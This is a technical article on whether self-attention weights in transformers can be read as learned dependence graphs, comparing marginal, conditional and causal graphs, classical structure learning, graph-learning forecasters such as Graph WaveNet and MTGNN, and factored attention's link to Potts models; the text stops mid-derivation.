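# Self-attention as a way to learn graphs from data, and whether attention weights reflect dependence

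## Dependence graphs and self-attention

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, uses self-attention to update each piece of its input with information from the other pieces. Self-attention computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every pair of pieces, and these weights form a square matrix. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, where the pieces are words or fragments of words. Researchers have since applied it to sensor readings, gene expression levels, table columns and positions in proteins. The matrix then has one row and one column for each measured quantity, which is the usual way to write down a graph. It can therefore be read as a graph, learned from data, of which quantities depend on which, though the weights may not reflect dependence.

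*Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (Drton and Maathuis, 2016) reviews statistical methods for estimating graphs from data, a task that long predates transformers. An edge can mean several things in that literature, and the same data can give different graphs depending on the meaning. Checking an attention matrix against "the true graph" therefore requires first choosing what an edge means.

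### What an edge can mean

A variable is one measured quantity, such as the expression level of one gene or one column of a table. A dependence graph has variables as its nodes, and its edges mark a specified kind of dependence between them. An example with three variables shows how much the graph depends on which kind is chosen. X0 has a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). X1 is 0.8 times X0 plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.36, and X2 is 0.8 times X1 plus new independent noise of the same variance. All three variables then have variance 1. Neighbours in the chain X0 - X1 - X2 have a correlation of 0.8, and the two ends have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

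Two variables are marginally dependent if knowing one changes the distribution of the other when nothing else is held fixed. Correlation measures linear dependence, while mutual information measures dependence of any form. For two Gaussian variables with correlation r, mutual information equals −½ log(1 − r²), which is 0.51 for neighbours in the chain and 0.26 for the two ends. All three pairs are marginally dependent, so the graph of marginal dependence is a triangle.

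Conditional dependence is a stricter relation: two variables are conditionally dependent if they stay related after all the other variables are known. X0 and X2 fail this test. X0 influences X2 only by way of X1, so once X1 is known, X0 adds nothing. For Gaussian variables one can read this off the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, in which a zero entry means that the two variables are independent given the rest. For the chain it is:

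| | X0 | X1 | X2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X0 | 2.78 | −2.22 | 0 |
| X1 | −2.22 | 4.56 | −2.22 |
| X2 | 0 | −2.22 | 2.78 |

X0 and X2 have a correlation of 0.64, but their entry in the precision matrix Ω is exactly 0. The precision matrix also gives the best linear prediction of each variable from the others. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) write the coefficient on variable b in the prediction of variable a as −Ω_ab/Ω_aa. For predicting X2, the coefficient is 2.22/2.78 = 0.8 on X1 and 0 on X0. If only X0 were available, its coefficient would be 0.64 and the error variance would be 0.59, compared with 0.36 when X1 is available.

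A Markov random field is a probability model on an undirected graph in which any two variables not joined by an edge are conditionally independent given all the others. If the joint density is positive everywhere, this is equivalent to each variable being independent of the rest of the graph given its neighbours, so the best prediction of a variable needs only its neighbours. By the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, such a density is also a product of functions, each involving only variables that are all joined to one another. In the Ising model, for example, every variable is −1 or 1, and each edge contributes one factor with its own interaction strength. The Potts model extends this to variables with more than two states.

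Whether two variables are conditionally dependent depends on which other variables are included. If X1 is not measured, the precision matrix of X0 and X2 has an off-diagonal entry of −1.08, and the edge between them returns. Drton and Maathuis show that, for Gaussian data, omitting a variable typically produces nonzero entries in the precision matrix between the variables on either side of it. A graph over a few hundred genes may therefore contain edges that would vanish if the study had measured a few more.

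A causal graph is a directed graph whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. It can be used to predict what happens when an experimenter sets a variable. The recipe above has the causal graph X0 → X1 → X2, but the reversed recipe, X2 → X1 → X0, produces exactly the same joint distribution, as does a fork in which X1 causes both X0 and X2. No amount of observational Gaussian data can therefore distinguish the three. An experiment that sets X1 can, because only X2 responds under the original recipe, only X0 under the reversed one, and both under the fork. This ambiguity depends on the noise being Gaussian. If the equations are linear and the noise is uniform, the direction of the arrow can be detected from the data, as Drton and Maathuis illustrate with a two-variable example.

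Conditioning on a third variable can also make two independent variables dependent. Suppose X0 and X2 are independent and both cause X1, which makes X1 a collider. Let X1 = 0.6X0 + 0.6X2 + noise. The correlation between X0 and X2 is 0, but they are dependent given X1: if X1 is high and X0 is low, then X2 is probably high. Their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of X1, is −0.56.

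| An edge marks | Chain X0 → X1 → X2 | Collider X0 → X1 ← X2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal dependence | all three pairs | X0 - X1 and X1 - X2 |
| Conditional dependence given the rest | X0 - X1 and X1 - X2 | all three pairs |
| Direct causation | X0 → X1 and X1 → X2 | X0 → X1 and X2 → X1 |

So the conditional dependence graph cannot always be obtained by removing edges from the marginal dependence graph, and neither graph is generally the same as the causal graph with its edge directions removed.

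### Classical structure learning

Classical methods each estimate one predefined kind of edge. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, estimates the causal graph using conditional independence tests. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever it finds the pair independent, first with nothing held fixed, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. On the chain, it deletes nothing in the first round because all three correlations are far from zero. In the next round, it finds X0 and X2 independent given X1 and removes their edge. It then concludes that X1 is not a collider and returns X0 - X1 - X2 without arrows, because the data support three directed versions equally well. The algorithm can require many tests. With 100 variables and at most three neighbours each, the worst-case bound in *Structure Learning of Probabilistic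 Graphical Models* (2011) comes to about 1.6 billion.

Other methods estimate the undirected graph of conditional dependence. For Gaussian data, this means finding which entries of the precision matrix are zero. Estimates from finite samples contain no exact zeros unless the method sets them. The graphical lasso maximises the Gaussian likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute entries, which pushes weak entries to exactly zero. *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2007) presents an algorithm that solved problems with 1,000 variables in about a minute in the worst cases. Neighbourhood selection (Meinshausen and Bühlmann) instead regresses each variable on all the others under a similar penalty and connects it to those with nonzero coefficients. Pseudo-likelihood is a closely related training objective that sums the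 log-probability of each variable given all the others.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the penalty that predicts best in neighbourhood selection does not recover the graph. In their example, only one pair of variables is dependent. As the sample and the number of variables grow, the probability that the best-predicting penalty selects a wrong neighbourhood for a member of that pair goes to 1, because many noise variables get small nonzero coefficients. A larger penalty predicts slightly worse but recovers the graph.

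Marginal dependence alone is enough to recover the true graph in the special case where it is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two nodes. The Chow-Liu method adds edges in decreasing order of mutual information and skips any edge that would close a loop. On the chain, it accepts the two edges with mutual information 0.51 and rejects the one with 0.26.

### How self-attention computes its weights

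A transformer represents each piece of its input as a token, which is a vector of numbers. In a table, each variable becomes one token. In a time series, each value of each variable may become a token, so ten variables over twenty time steps make two hundred tokens.

Take token i with vector h_i. The layer multiplies h_i by three trained matrices to obtain a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score of the pair (i, j) is the dot product of the query of i with the key of j, divided by √d_k, where d_k is the length of those vectors. (Without the division the scores grow with d_k, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave the softmax with gradients too small to train on.) A softmax then turns all the scores in row i into positive weights that sum to 1:

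w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight w_ij. If one stacks the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The softmax runs along each row separately. A layer can mask chosen pairs by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Models that predict the future from the past use masking to block attention to later time steps.

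One such set of weights makes up a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own trained matrices, then joins their outputs, adds the result to the token's old vector and passes it through a small feed-forward network. The next layer does the same with the new vectors. An attention map is the full matrix of weights from one head, or an average of several such matrices. In the original transformer, the encoder, which is the half that reads the input sentence, has six layers with eight heads each, so it produces 48 attention maps for a single sentence, one per head.

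It is easy to build a head for the chain by hand. Let the queries and keys depend only on which variable a token belongs to, choose them so that each score equals the correlation of the two variables, and mask every token's weight on itself. For X2 the scores are 0.64 for X0 and 0.8 for X1, and the softmax gives exp(0.64)/(exp(0.64) + exp(0.8)) = 0.46 and 0.54. The full map is:

| Token updated | Weight on X0 | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 |
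| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X0 | masked | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| X1 | 0.50 | masked | 0.50 |
| X2 | 0.46 | 0.54 | masked |

A similarity graph barely distinguishes the indirect link from the direct one. The pair whose precision entry is zero gets a weight of 0.46, almost as much as a true neighbour.

The formula does not force a trained head to behave like this. Scores are free parameters, not correlations, and a gap of 4 between the scores of X1 and X0 would give them weights of 0.98 and 0.02 for X2. The attention map can look like either the marginal graph or the conditional graph, and the formula does not determine which of them, if either, training produces.

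### From attention map to graph

Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, makes the link to graphs exact. A graph neural network takes a graph as input, and each node sums the messages from its neighbours to update its own vector. A graph attention network weights the messages with the same softmax as above, except that the sum runs only over neighbours. If the sum runs over all tokens, the result is self-attention. A transformer is thus a graph neural network on a complete graph, where every token is joined to every other and the weights determine how much each edge carries. It needs no graph in advance, which is a good part of the appeal for sensors or genes, where the graph is unknown.

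The matrix of attention weights is a weighted directed graph. *Graph Variate Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a row-stochastic adjacency matrix (each row sums to 1) and treats row i as the outgoing edges of token i. Joshi's messages travel the other way, from token j to the token i that they help update. Both conventions describe the same numbers, but a reader comparing drawings from different papers has to check which way the arrows point. The arrows are not causal in either convention. In the hand-built head, all the scores are symmetric, but the weight from row X0 on X1 is 0.54, while the weight from row X1 on X0 is 0.50. This asymmetry comes entirely from the normalisation, because X1 has two equally good candidates and each row must sum to 1.

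In language, the size of the attention map varies with the length of the sentence. For a table with p columns, it is always p by p, the size of an adjacency matrix over the variables, which is why Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) treat it as a proxy for one in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*. They also use the chain x0 - x1 - x2 to show what a good map should contain. A model that predicts x2 from x0 accumulates noise over two links, so it should learn to rely on x1. In a time series with one token per variable and time step, each entry of the map links two variables at particular time steps, so getting a graph over the variables requires pooling the entries into one number per pair.

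A correlation or a precision entry describes a whole population. An attention map describes one input, because the layer computes queries and keys from that input's token vectors, so two patients' gene readings produce different sets of maps. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, stress this difference from methods that fit one fixed graph, and they count it as a strength where dependence changes over time or between regimes. It is a complication for someone who wants a single graph, because an average of the maps may not describe any input. For example, if X2's attention weight on X1 is 0.9 in half of the inputs and 0.1 in the other half, the average is 0.5, a weight that occurs in none of them.

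Averaging is nevertheless the common choice. Dubbeldam and colleagues average the maps over test samples, heads and layers, and then correct for the diagonal and for the softmax normalisation. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) averages over heads but multiplies the matrices of successive layers to trace how information travels through intermediate tokens. The two rules can give different results even when every attention map matches the true graph. Suppose a model has two layers whose maps both follow the chain exactly. X0 and X2 each split their weight equally between themselves and X1, and X1 splits its weight equally over all three. The average of the layers has a zero between X0 and X2. The product has 0.17 there, since X2 draws on X1 in the second layer and X1 had already drawn on X0 in the first. The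 0.17 is correct as a measure of information flow, but X0 and X2 are conditionally independent given X1, so a graph of conditional dependence should have a zero there.

A readout is the rule that turns a trained model into a graph, and most readouts end by reducing a matrix of scores to a set of edges. A softmax never returns an exact zero, so the raw graph joins every pair of variables. Wang and colleagues use two cutting rules on gradient-based scores rather than attention weights, though both rules work on any matrix. One keeps the k highest entries for each target variable, and the other keeps every entry above the value it would have if all candidates shared equally. On the hand-built head, where each row has two candidates, the equal-share rule keeps only the entries of 0.54. X1 then appears in the rows of X0 and X2, while its own row is empty. Requiring support from only one of an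 edge's two rows gives the correct chain, while requiring support from both leaves no edges. The same choice arises in neighbourhood selection when two regressions disagree, and Drton and Maathuis call the options the "or" rule and the "and" rule. Critics object that, whatever the readout, a large weight need not mean a large influence on the output.

### Scoring an estimated graph

When the true graph is known, as with simulated data, graph recovery is how closely the estimated graph matches it. Most studies measure it with one of a few scores.

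ROC AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of true edges scoring above a threshold against the share of non-edges above it, as the threshold moves through all the scores. It needs no single cut-off. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen non-edge (*CausalDynamics*, a 2025 benchmark for causal discovery), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters. Dubbeldam and colleagues regard this as a lenient test. It is very lenient for the hand-built head, whose true edges score 0.50 and 0.54 and whose non-edge scores 0.46, because these close scores still give an ROC AUC of 1.

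Ranking pairs by correlation is less reliable when a graph's links differ in strength. Suppose the data include two more variables, X3 and X4, which correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0 with the chain. Among the ten pairs, the indirect link X0 - X2, at 0.64, then ranks above the true edge X3 - X4. Of the 21 comparisons between a true edge and a non-edge, 20 are still correct, so ROC AUC is 0.95.

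Precision is the share of proposed edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges that the method proposes. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are. These scores need a definite set of proposed edges, so the cutting rule affects them. Drton and Maathuis supply a sobering case from real data. They ran neighbourhood selection on expression measurements of 87 *E. coli* genes in 804 samples and obtained 352 edges, of which 24 were among the 124 interactions already known to biologists. That is a precision of 0.07, a recall of 0.19 and an F1 of 0.10. Random guessing would have reached a precision of about 0.03, and the chance that 352 random edges would include 24 or more of the known ones is about 0.00015. There was signal in the estimate, but most of the known network was missing from it. (Some of the other 328 edges may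 be real interactions that nobody had documented, which is a standing difficulty with biological reference graphs.)

Precision among the top-ranked edges is the share of correct edges among a fixed number of the highest-scoring pairs, so it doesn't require choosing a score threshold. Work on proteins uses it to evaluate predicted contacts, which are pairs of positions that lie close together in the folded molecule. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports precision at L/2, the share of correct predictions among the top L/2 long-range contacts in a protein of length L. In the five-variable example above, two of the top three pairs are true edges, so the precision is 0.67.

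The gap between precision among the top-ranked pairs and ROC AUC widens as graphs become sparser. For example, 100 variables form 4,950 pairs. If 100 of these pairs are true edges, and a method ranks 100 false edges above them and all other non-edges below them, each true edge still outranks 4,750 of the 4,850 non-edges. ROC AUC is then 0.98, but precision among the top 100 pairs is zero. *CausalDynamics* therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level falls as the graph becomes sparser. Studies also compute these areas differently. *A universal data based method for reconstructing complex networks with binary-state dynamics* (2015) computes both areas separately for each node and averages them over nodes, while other studies pool all pairs of the graph into one ranking.

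## The view that attention weights are a usable learned graph

Researchers who build models that learn a graph usually start from a forecasting problem. For example, a model might have to predict the next hour of readings from a few hundred speed sensors on a city's highways. A jam on one road slows the roads that feed it, so a graph neural network suits the task, but it needs a graph as input. For traffic, researchers usually build the graph from road distances. For exchange rates, factory sensors or the columns of a census table, there is often nothing to build it from.

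An existing graph can also be wrong. *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a recommendation system in which two linked users have different tastes, while two users with the same tastes have no link. Attention restricted to the given edges can weaken the false link but cannot add the missing one. *Connecting the Dots* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) notes that most collections of time series come with no explicit graph, so a model has to discover the relations from the data. Both papers train the graph and the forecaster together to reduce forecast error.

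### Training the matrix directly

An adaptive adjacency is a matrix of edge weights that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. The one in Graph WaveNet starts from two vectors of ten numbers for each sensor, one for its role as a source and one for its role as a target, with random initial values. If E1 and E2 hold these vectors, one row per sensor, the matrix is

A = softmax(ReLU(E1 E2ᵀ))

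The product E1 E2ᵀ contains one score for each ordered pair of sensors. The ReLU function replaces negative scores with zero, and the softmax normalises each row to give A. The network then mixes the sensors' features using A and A squared, so each sensor receives information from its neighbours and from their neighbours. Gradient descent on the forecast error updates E1 and E2. If one sensor's past helps to forecast another, the weight between them tends to grow, even without a road map.

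The formula is close to self-attention, with E1 as the queries and E2 as the keys. However, the queries and keys here are free parameters of each sensor, while a transformer computes them from the current readings. An adaptive adjacency is therefore one attention map used for every input.

Wu and colleagues use the ReLU to eliminate weak connections, but the softmax partly undoes this by giving a score of 0 a positive weight, since exp(0) is 1. Scores of 2, 0.5 and −1 become 2, 0.5 and 0 after the ReLU, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. In a network of 207 sensors, if one connection in a row had a score of 2 and the rest had 0, that connection would get a weight of 0.035 and the other 206 would share the remaining 0.965.

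MTGNN, the model in *Connecting the Dots*, produces real zeros. It also starts from two trained vectors per variable, passes them through small trained layers to get matrices M1 and M2, and computes

A = ReLU(tanh(α(M1 M2ᵀ − M2 M1ᵀ)))

The subtraction makes every link one-way. Suppose the entry of M1 M2ᵀ is 0.5 for the pair (i, j) and 0.2 for (j, i), and α is 3, the value Wu and colleagues used. The weight for (i, j) is then tanh(0.9) = 0.72. The value for (j, i) is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. The layer then keeps only the k largest entries in each row and sets the rest to zero.

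MTGNN's designers chose in advance to make its links one-way and to limit each sensor to k neighbors. They made the links one-way because they expected a change at one place to cause a change at another, so MTGNN cannot represent two sensors that influence each other. For the traffic data they set k to 20, which caps the graph of 207 sensors at 4,140 edges, however many dependencies there really are. The road-distance graph for the same sensors has 1,515 edges.

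### Computing a new graph for every input

Attention across variables needs no stored matrix. In *iTransformer*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier forecasting transformers for packing the readings of all variables at one moment into a single token and applying attention over time. The resulting attention map links moments, and the relations between variables are lost inside the tokens. In iTransformer, a small network instead converts the whole recent history of each variable into one token, and self-attention runs over these tokens, so 300 variables give a 300 by 300 map for each head and layer. The feed-forward part then processes each variable separately, and a final layer turns each token into a forecast.

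Liu and colleagues argue that because the layer normalises every token before computing the attention scores, these scores "can somewhat reveal the variate-wise correlation", and strongly correlated variables get more weight. They consider attention between variables more natural and more interpretable than attention over time. They present pictures of the score maps to support their claim about correlation.

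FT-Transformer, which Gorishniy and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the same idea to tables. It turns each cell of a row into a token. For a numerical column it multiplies the value by a trained vector and adds a trained offset, and for a categorical column it looks up a trained vector for the category. It then predicts the target from one extra token. A table with ten input columns gives an 11 by 11 attention map per head, and the 10 by 10 block between the columns is the candidate graph. Training adjusts that block only to improve the target prediction, and the model never has to predict one input column from another.

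In both models, the map can change with the data, unlike a stored matrix. An input-dependent graph was considered for MTGNN but rejected, because a model that had to learn the graph and also let it vary with the input proved very hard to train to convergence, and because stable relations that a person can inspect were preferred.

### Forecasts with and without the learned graph

The main evidence that these graphs are good is that they improve forecasts. The cleanest comparison in the Graph WaveNet paper keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the adjacency matrix. It uses traffic speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and measures the mean absolute error of forecasts up to an hour ahead.

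| Graph given to the model | Los Angeles | Bay Area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.58 | 1.80 |
| Road distances, one direction | 3.13 | 1.62 |
| Learned only | 3.10 | 1.61 |
| Road distances, both directions | 3.08 | 1.59 |
| Road distances, both directions, plus learned | 3.04 | 1.58 |

The strongest result for this view is that a matrix that began as random numbers did about as well as a map of the roads. In Los Angeles, it cut the error by 13% compared with using no graph. Adding it to the complete road graph cut the error by only about 1%.

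In Wu and colleagues' MTGNN experiments on the Los Angeles data, the validation error was 2.77 with the learned graph and 2.90 with a graph of road distances. Removing the graph layers altogether also gave 2.90, so the road graph did not improve the model. A graph recomputed for each input, as in attention, gave 2.81. MTGNN did not improve on earlier models for exchange rates, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the graph, with only eight series, is too small and the training examples too few.

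iTransformer has a similar pattern of gains. Its mean squared error on four Californian traffic datasets averaged 0.119, against 0.217 for PatchTST, a strong transformer that treats each variable on its own. On electricity use the figures were 0.178 and 0.205. On the ETT datasets, which record only seven variables each, iTransformer scored 0.383 and PatchTST 0.381. Attention across variables seems to pay when there are many related series.

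Other groups have also found that Graph WaveNet performs well. *Towards Efficient Large Scale Spatial-Temporal Time Series Forecasting via Improved Inverted Transformers* (2025) lists average errors on San Diego traffic of 26.73 for a recurrent network without a graph, 20.35 for STGCN, which uses a predefined graph, and 18.12 for Graph WaveNet. These models differ in much more than their graphs, as do iTransformer and PatchTST, so the gaps in error do not measure what the learned weights contribute.

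### Replacing the learned weights

A forecast can improve because the model sees other variables, or because it has worked out which of them matter. Only the second would make the attention map informative as a graph. Fore, Inder and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context*, separated the two in Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model whose attention layers run across a group of series. They left the trained model alone except for its attention maps, which they replaced in four steps:

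- Each series attends only to itself, so the model forecasts every series separately.
- Every series in the group gets the same weight.
- The model's own weights return, but with the weights on the other series shuffled within each row.
- The learned weights return to their proper places.

Equal weights describe a graph that connects all series equally, so they carry no information about which series depend on which. Only the step from shuffled to learned weights depends on which series gets which weight. The table gives the gain at each step, as a percentage of the error of separate forecasts, for groups of eight related stations at the shorter of the study's two forecast lengths.

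| Stations | Equal weights | Shuffled weights | Learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantic and Gulf tide gauges | +5.16 | +1.15 | +8.15 |
| Pacific tide gauges | +5.26 | +2.82 | +2.31 |
| US climate stations | +1.79 | +0.04 | +1.52 |
| US power load zones | +2.13 | −0.15 | +0.09 |
| European national power loads | +1.64 | +0.03 | +1.66 |

The learned placement made a clear difference in three of ten such settings, all of them tide gauges. A difference counted as clear if its 95% interval lay entirely beyond 0.1 percentage points. Equal weights already gave most of the benefit for the power load zones. For the other climate and power settings, the extra gain from learned weights was too uncertain to count as clear.

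Fore and colleagues also tested groups of eight stretches from one station's past, which Chronos-2 can use as examples. Here the learned weights clearly hurt in eight of ten settings, and in four the model did worse than if it had ignored the other series. When the stretches all started at the same point of the daily, weekly or tidal cycle, the weights clearly hurt in only two settings. The weights evidently depended on the timing of the cycles, even though all eight stretches came from the same station and were equally related to it.

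This is evidence against reading a general-purpose forecaster's attention map as a graph, but weaker evidence against Graph WaveNet or MTGNN. Averaging works well among eight stations chosen because they behave alike, but would probably work badly among 207 sensors spread over a city. All the edits were made after training, and Fore and colleagues point out that a model trained from the start with equal weights might behave differently. They also cannot explain why tide gauges are the exception.

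### Inspecting the learned graphs

Builders also check whether the matrices make sense. In Graph WaveNet's heat map for Los Angeles, the column for sensor 9, which is near an intersection of several main roads, has many high values, while the column for sensor 47, which is on a single road, has few. *Connecting the Dots* includes a case study that compares two sets of neighbours for sensor 55. The three nearest by road distance have readings that rise and fall together with those of sensor 55. The three that MTGNN chose are farther away along the same road, and their readings give earlier warning of extreme traffic at sensor 55. This makes them more useful to a forecaster, and a distance-based graph would have missed them.

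Other readings of attention weights are harder to believe. Aykas and Mehrkanoon (2021), in *Multistream Graph Attention Networks for Wind Speed Forecasting*, trained an adjacency matrix and attention weights on weather data from seven Dutch cities, for which no graph was available. Their model forecast better than earlier ones. They concluded from the attention maps that the wind direction in Eelde has a significant influence on the wind speed in Rotterdam, and that rainfall in Eindhoven seems to affect Rotterdam's wind speed most. They had no independent check on either claim.

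Wu and Goodman (2022), in *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, did have known graphs to compare with. They trained a transformer to fill in hidden values in small probabilistic programs, short texts that define random variables line by line, and averaged the last layer's attention over the words of each line. When two pairs of variables were independent of each other, the model gave most weight to the variable's own pair. In a program with a common effect (the collider from the previous section), the weights changed from nearly zero on one variable to roughly uniform when the set of observed variables changed. The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence is heat maps for a handful of variables, with no score for how well the graph was recovered. The transformer also reads the program itself, where a line such as "x is a Gaussian around a" gives the edge directly,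 so the model did not have to find the graph in data.

### A chemical plant

In *Graph Neural Networks with Trainable Adjacency Matrices for Fault Diagnosis*, Kovalenko, Pozdnyakov and Makarov (2022) compared trained adjacency matrices with a correlation graph and with each other. They used a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measured and control variables, where the task is to recognise 28 kinds of fault. Five versions of a graph neural network each trained their own matrix, and one of these was MTGNN's one-way version. The baseline used a fixed graph of Pearson correlations, with values below 0.3 removed.

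The trained versions detected 92% to 93% of faulty states, against 89% for the correlation graph. They also raised more false alarms (1.1% to 4.1% against 0.6%) and had about twelve times as many parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the matrices alone. Kovalenko and colleagues therefore froze four of the trained matrices and put each into a smaller network of a different design, always with 4,557 parameters. This network detected 77% to 79% of faulty states with the trained matrices and 75% with the correlation graph, and the trained matrices also gave fewer false alarms. The gain is small, but it shows that the matrices contain information that a different network can use.

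The trained matrices did not resemble the correlation matrix. Kovalenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the matrices capture hidden dependencies, and some edges do make physical sense, such as those from the coolant flow into the reactor to the reactor's temperature and pressure. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, present a link between attention scores and correlation as a strength of iTransformer. Both can be right, since a graph of direct dependence should differ from a correlation matrix and a graph of marginal dependence should resemble one. Similarity or dissimilarity to the correlation matrix can therefore support a learned graph only if its builders have said which kind of dependence they are looking for.

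The differences between repeated runs are more troubling. Kovalenko and colleagues trained one model five times, with at most three edges per node. The same sensors had large total weights each time, but the matrices differed noticeably. The team suggests that influence can pass through different intermediate nodes, or that the plant's dependencies change as it operates. But all five runs used the same data, so the edges from a single run depend partly on the random initialization and are less reliable than the ranking of influential sensors.

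### From attention to a generation order

Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026), in *OrderGPT*, use an attention graph for generating data rather than forecasting. Models such as GPT generate data one item at a time, predicting each item from those before it. Text has a natural order, but the columns of a table do not. The order would not matter for a perfect model, but a model of limited capacity can predict X2 much more easily from its neighbour X1 than from X0 with X1 still missing. Yang and colleagues prove that for some chains of variables, the chain's own order works better than an average over random orders.

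To find a good order, they first train the model on randomly drawn orders. For each pair, they average the attention to variable j when the model predicts variable i, over all layers, heads and examples. They count only the orders in which j came before i, so that a pair does not score higher merely because it occurred more often. This gives a directed matrix A, which they combine into an undirected graph with the geometric mean of the two directions:

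W_ij = √(A_ij · A_ji)

The geometric mean favours mutual attention. Weights of 0.30 one way and 0.03 the other give 0.095, while 0.15 both ways gives 0.15, even though the first pair has a higher ordinary average. The method then places the variables on a line, with strongly linked variables close together, by minimising the sum of W_ij(z_i − z_j)² over all pairs, where the positions z have mean zero and unit length. Sorting the positions gives the order, and its direction is chosen so that later variables attend more to earlier ones. A small added network learns to predict these positions from A. Training moves gradually from random orders to the learned order, then keeps it fixed.

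Yang and colleagues scrambled the position labels of 1,024-token texts, and the method recovered the left-to-right order almost perfectly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.997 (1 means identical orders). Compared with random orders, it reduced perplexity on the WikiText-103 benchmark from 55.6 to 39.2 (lower is better). A control that followed the same training schedule but ended in an arbitrary fixed order reached 51.8, so most of the gain came from finding the right order.

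The other two datasets were human poses, with 133 joints, and a US census table with 68 columns.

| Order used in training | Pose error (mm) | Census loss per column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New random order for each example | 115.2 | 0.3327 |
| One random order throughout | 99.3 | 0.3260 |
| Order of the original dataset | 80.8 | 0.3258 |
| Learned order | 79.4 | 0.3255 |

On the census data, 93% of the improvement over random orders came from keeping the order fixed, whichever order it was, and the rest came from the attention graph. The graph placed some related columns close together, such as occupation and industry (two positions apart), but it left two income columns 24 positions apart.

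A graph can also give a good order of the variables without having the correct edges. For the hand-built head from the previous section, the geometric mean gives weights of 0.52 for X0 - X1 and X1 - X2 and 0.46 for X0 - X2, so all three pairs are connected almost equally. The spectral step still puts the variables at −0.71, 0 and 0.71, in the correct order, because adding a constant to the weights of all pairs does not affect the sorting. Yang and colleagues call the averaged weights "model-induced relational signals rather than estimates of causal influence", and note that a low prediction loss need not determine the attention weights, since other parts of the model can compensate for them.

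### What a good forecast implies about the graph

In the three-variable chain, a false edge from X0 does not change the error in predicting X2 as long as the true edge from X1 is present. Accuracy therefore falls when a true neighbour is missing but, with enough data, barely changes when a superfluous one is added. With limited data, superfluous edges do add noise, but Meinshausen and Bühlmann's result shows that tuning for the best prediction still selects wrong neighbours. Even a missing edge may not reduce accuracy if the network passes information over two steps, as Graph WaveNet does.

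Wu and colleagues tried three formulas for MTGNN's learned matrix on the Los Angeles data. One makes the scores symmetric, one allows a different weight in each direction, and one allows a link in only one direction between any two sensors. The validation errors were 2.774, 2.776 and 2.772, with standard deviations between 0.009 and 0.019 over ten runs. The formulas differ on whether two sensors can influence each other, but their forecast errors are too close to choose between them.

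Forecast accuracy is still good evidence that a learned graph is useful. The Los Angeles results show that a learned matrix can replace a road map as the input to a forecasting model, which is enough for someone who only wants forecasts. An engineer tracing a fault to its source needs the edges themselves to be right, and checking them requires a comparison with a graph known in advance. Kovalenko and colleagues list that comparison as further work.

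## Restricted attention layers that are dependence models

Different graphs can predict equally well, so forecast error cannot establish whether a learned matrix shows real dependence. Algebra can establish this for a simplified layer called factored attention, which computes its attention weights from positions alone and its values from content alone. Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2021) introduced the layer to study proteins in *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, then showed that its prediction for a hidden variable has the same formula as the conditional distribution of a Potts model, with the attention matrix in place of the couplings. A zero weight between two variables therefore means that they are conditionally independent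 given all the others. This is the strongest formal result in favour of reading attention as a graph, but an ordinary transformer does not meet its conditions.

### Matching the two formulas

Take a sequence of L positions, each holding one of C symbols. The symbols could be words or amino acids. In the Potts model that Rende and colleagues use, the probability of a whole sequence s is

P(s) = (1/Z) exp(β Σ_{i<j} J_ij U(s_i, s_j))

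Here J_ij is the coupling between positions i and j, and U(a, b) is the similarity between symbols a and b. The number β scales the couplings, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the textbook Potts model, U is 1 for equal symbols and 0 for different ones. Rende and colleagues allow any symmetric U, because some pairs of words or amino acids are more alike than others.

To get the distribution of position i given the rest, one divides P(s) by the sum of the same expression over all the symbols that could stand at i. Z cancels, and so does every factor that does not involve i:

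P(s_i = a | rest) = exp(β Σ_j J_ij U(a, s_j)) / Σ_b exp(β Σ_j J_ij U(b, s_j))

The sums over j run over the other positions.

An ordinary attention layer adds a vector for the symbol to a vector for the position and computes queries, keys and values from the total. In factored attention, the queries and keys see only the position, and the values see only the symbol. The attention matrix A is therefore the same for every input, like the adaptive adjacencies of the previous section. To predict a hidden symbol at position i, the layer gives each candidate symbol a the score

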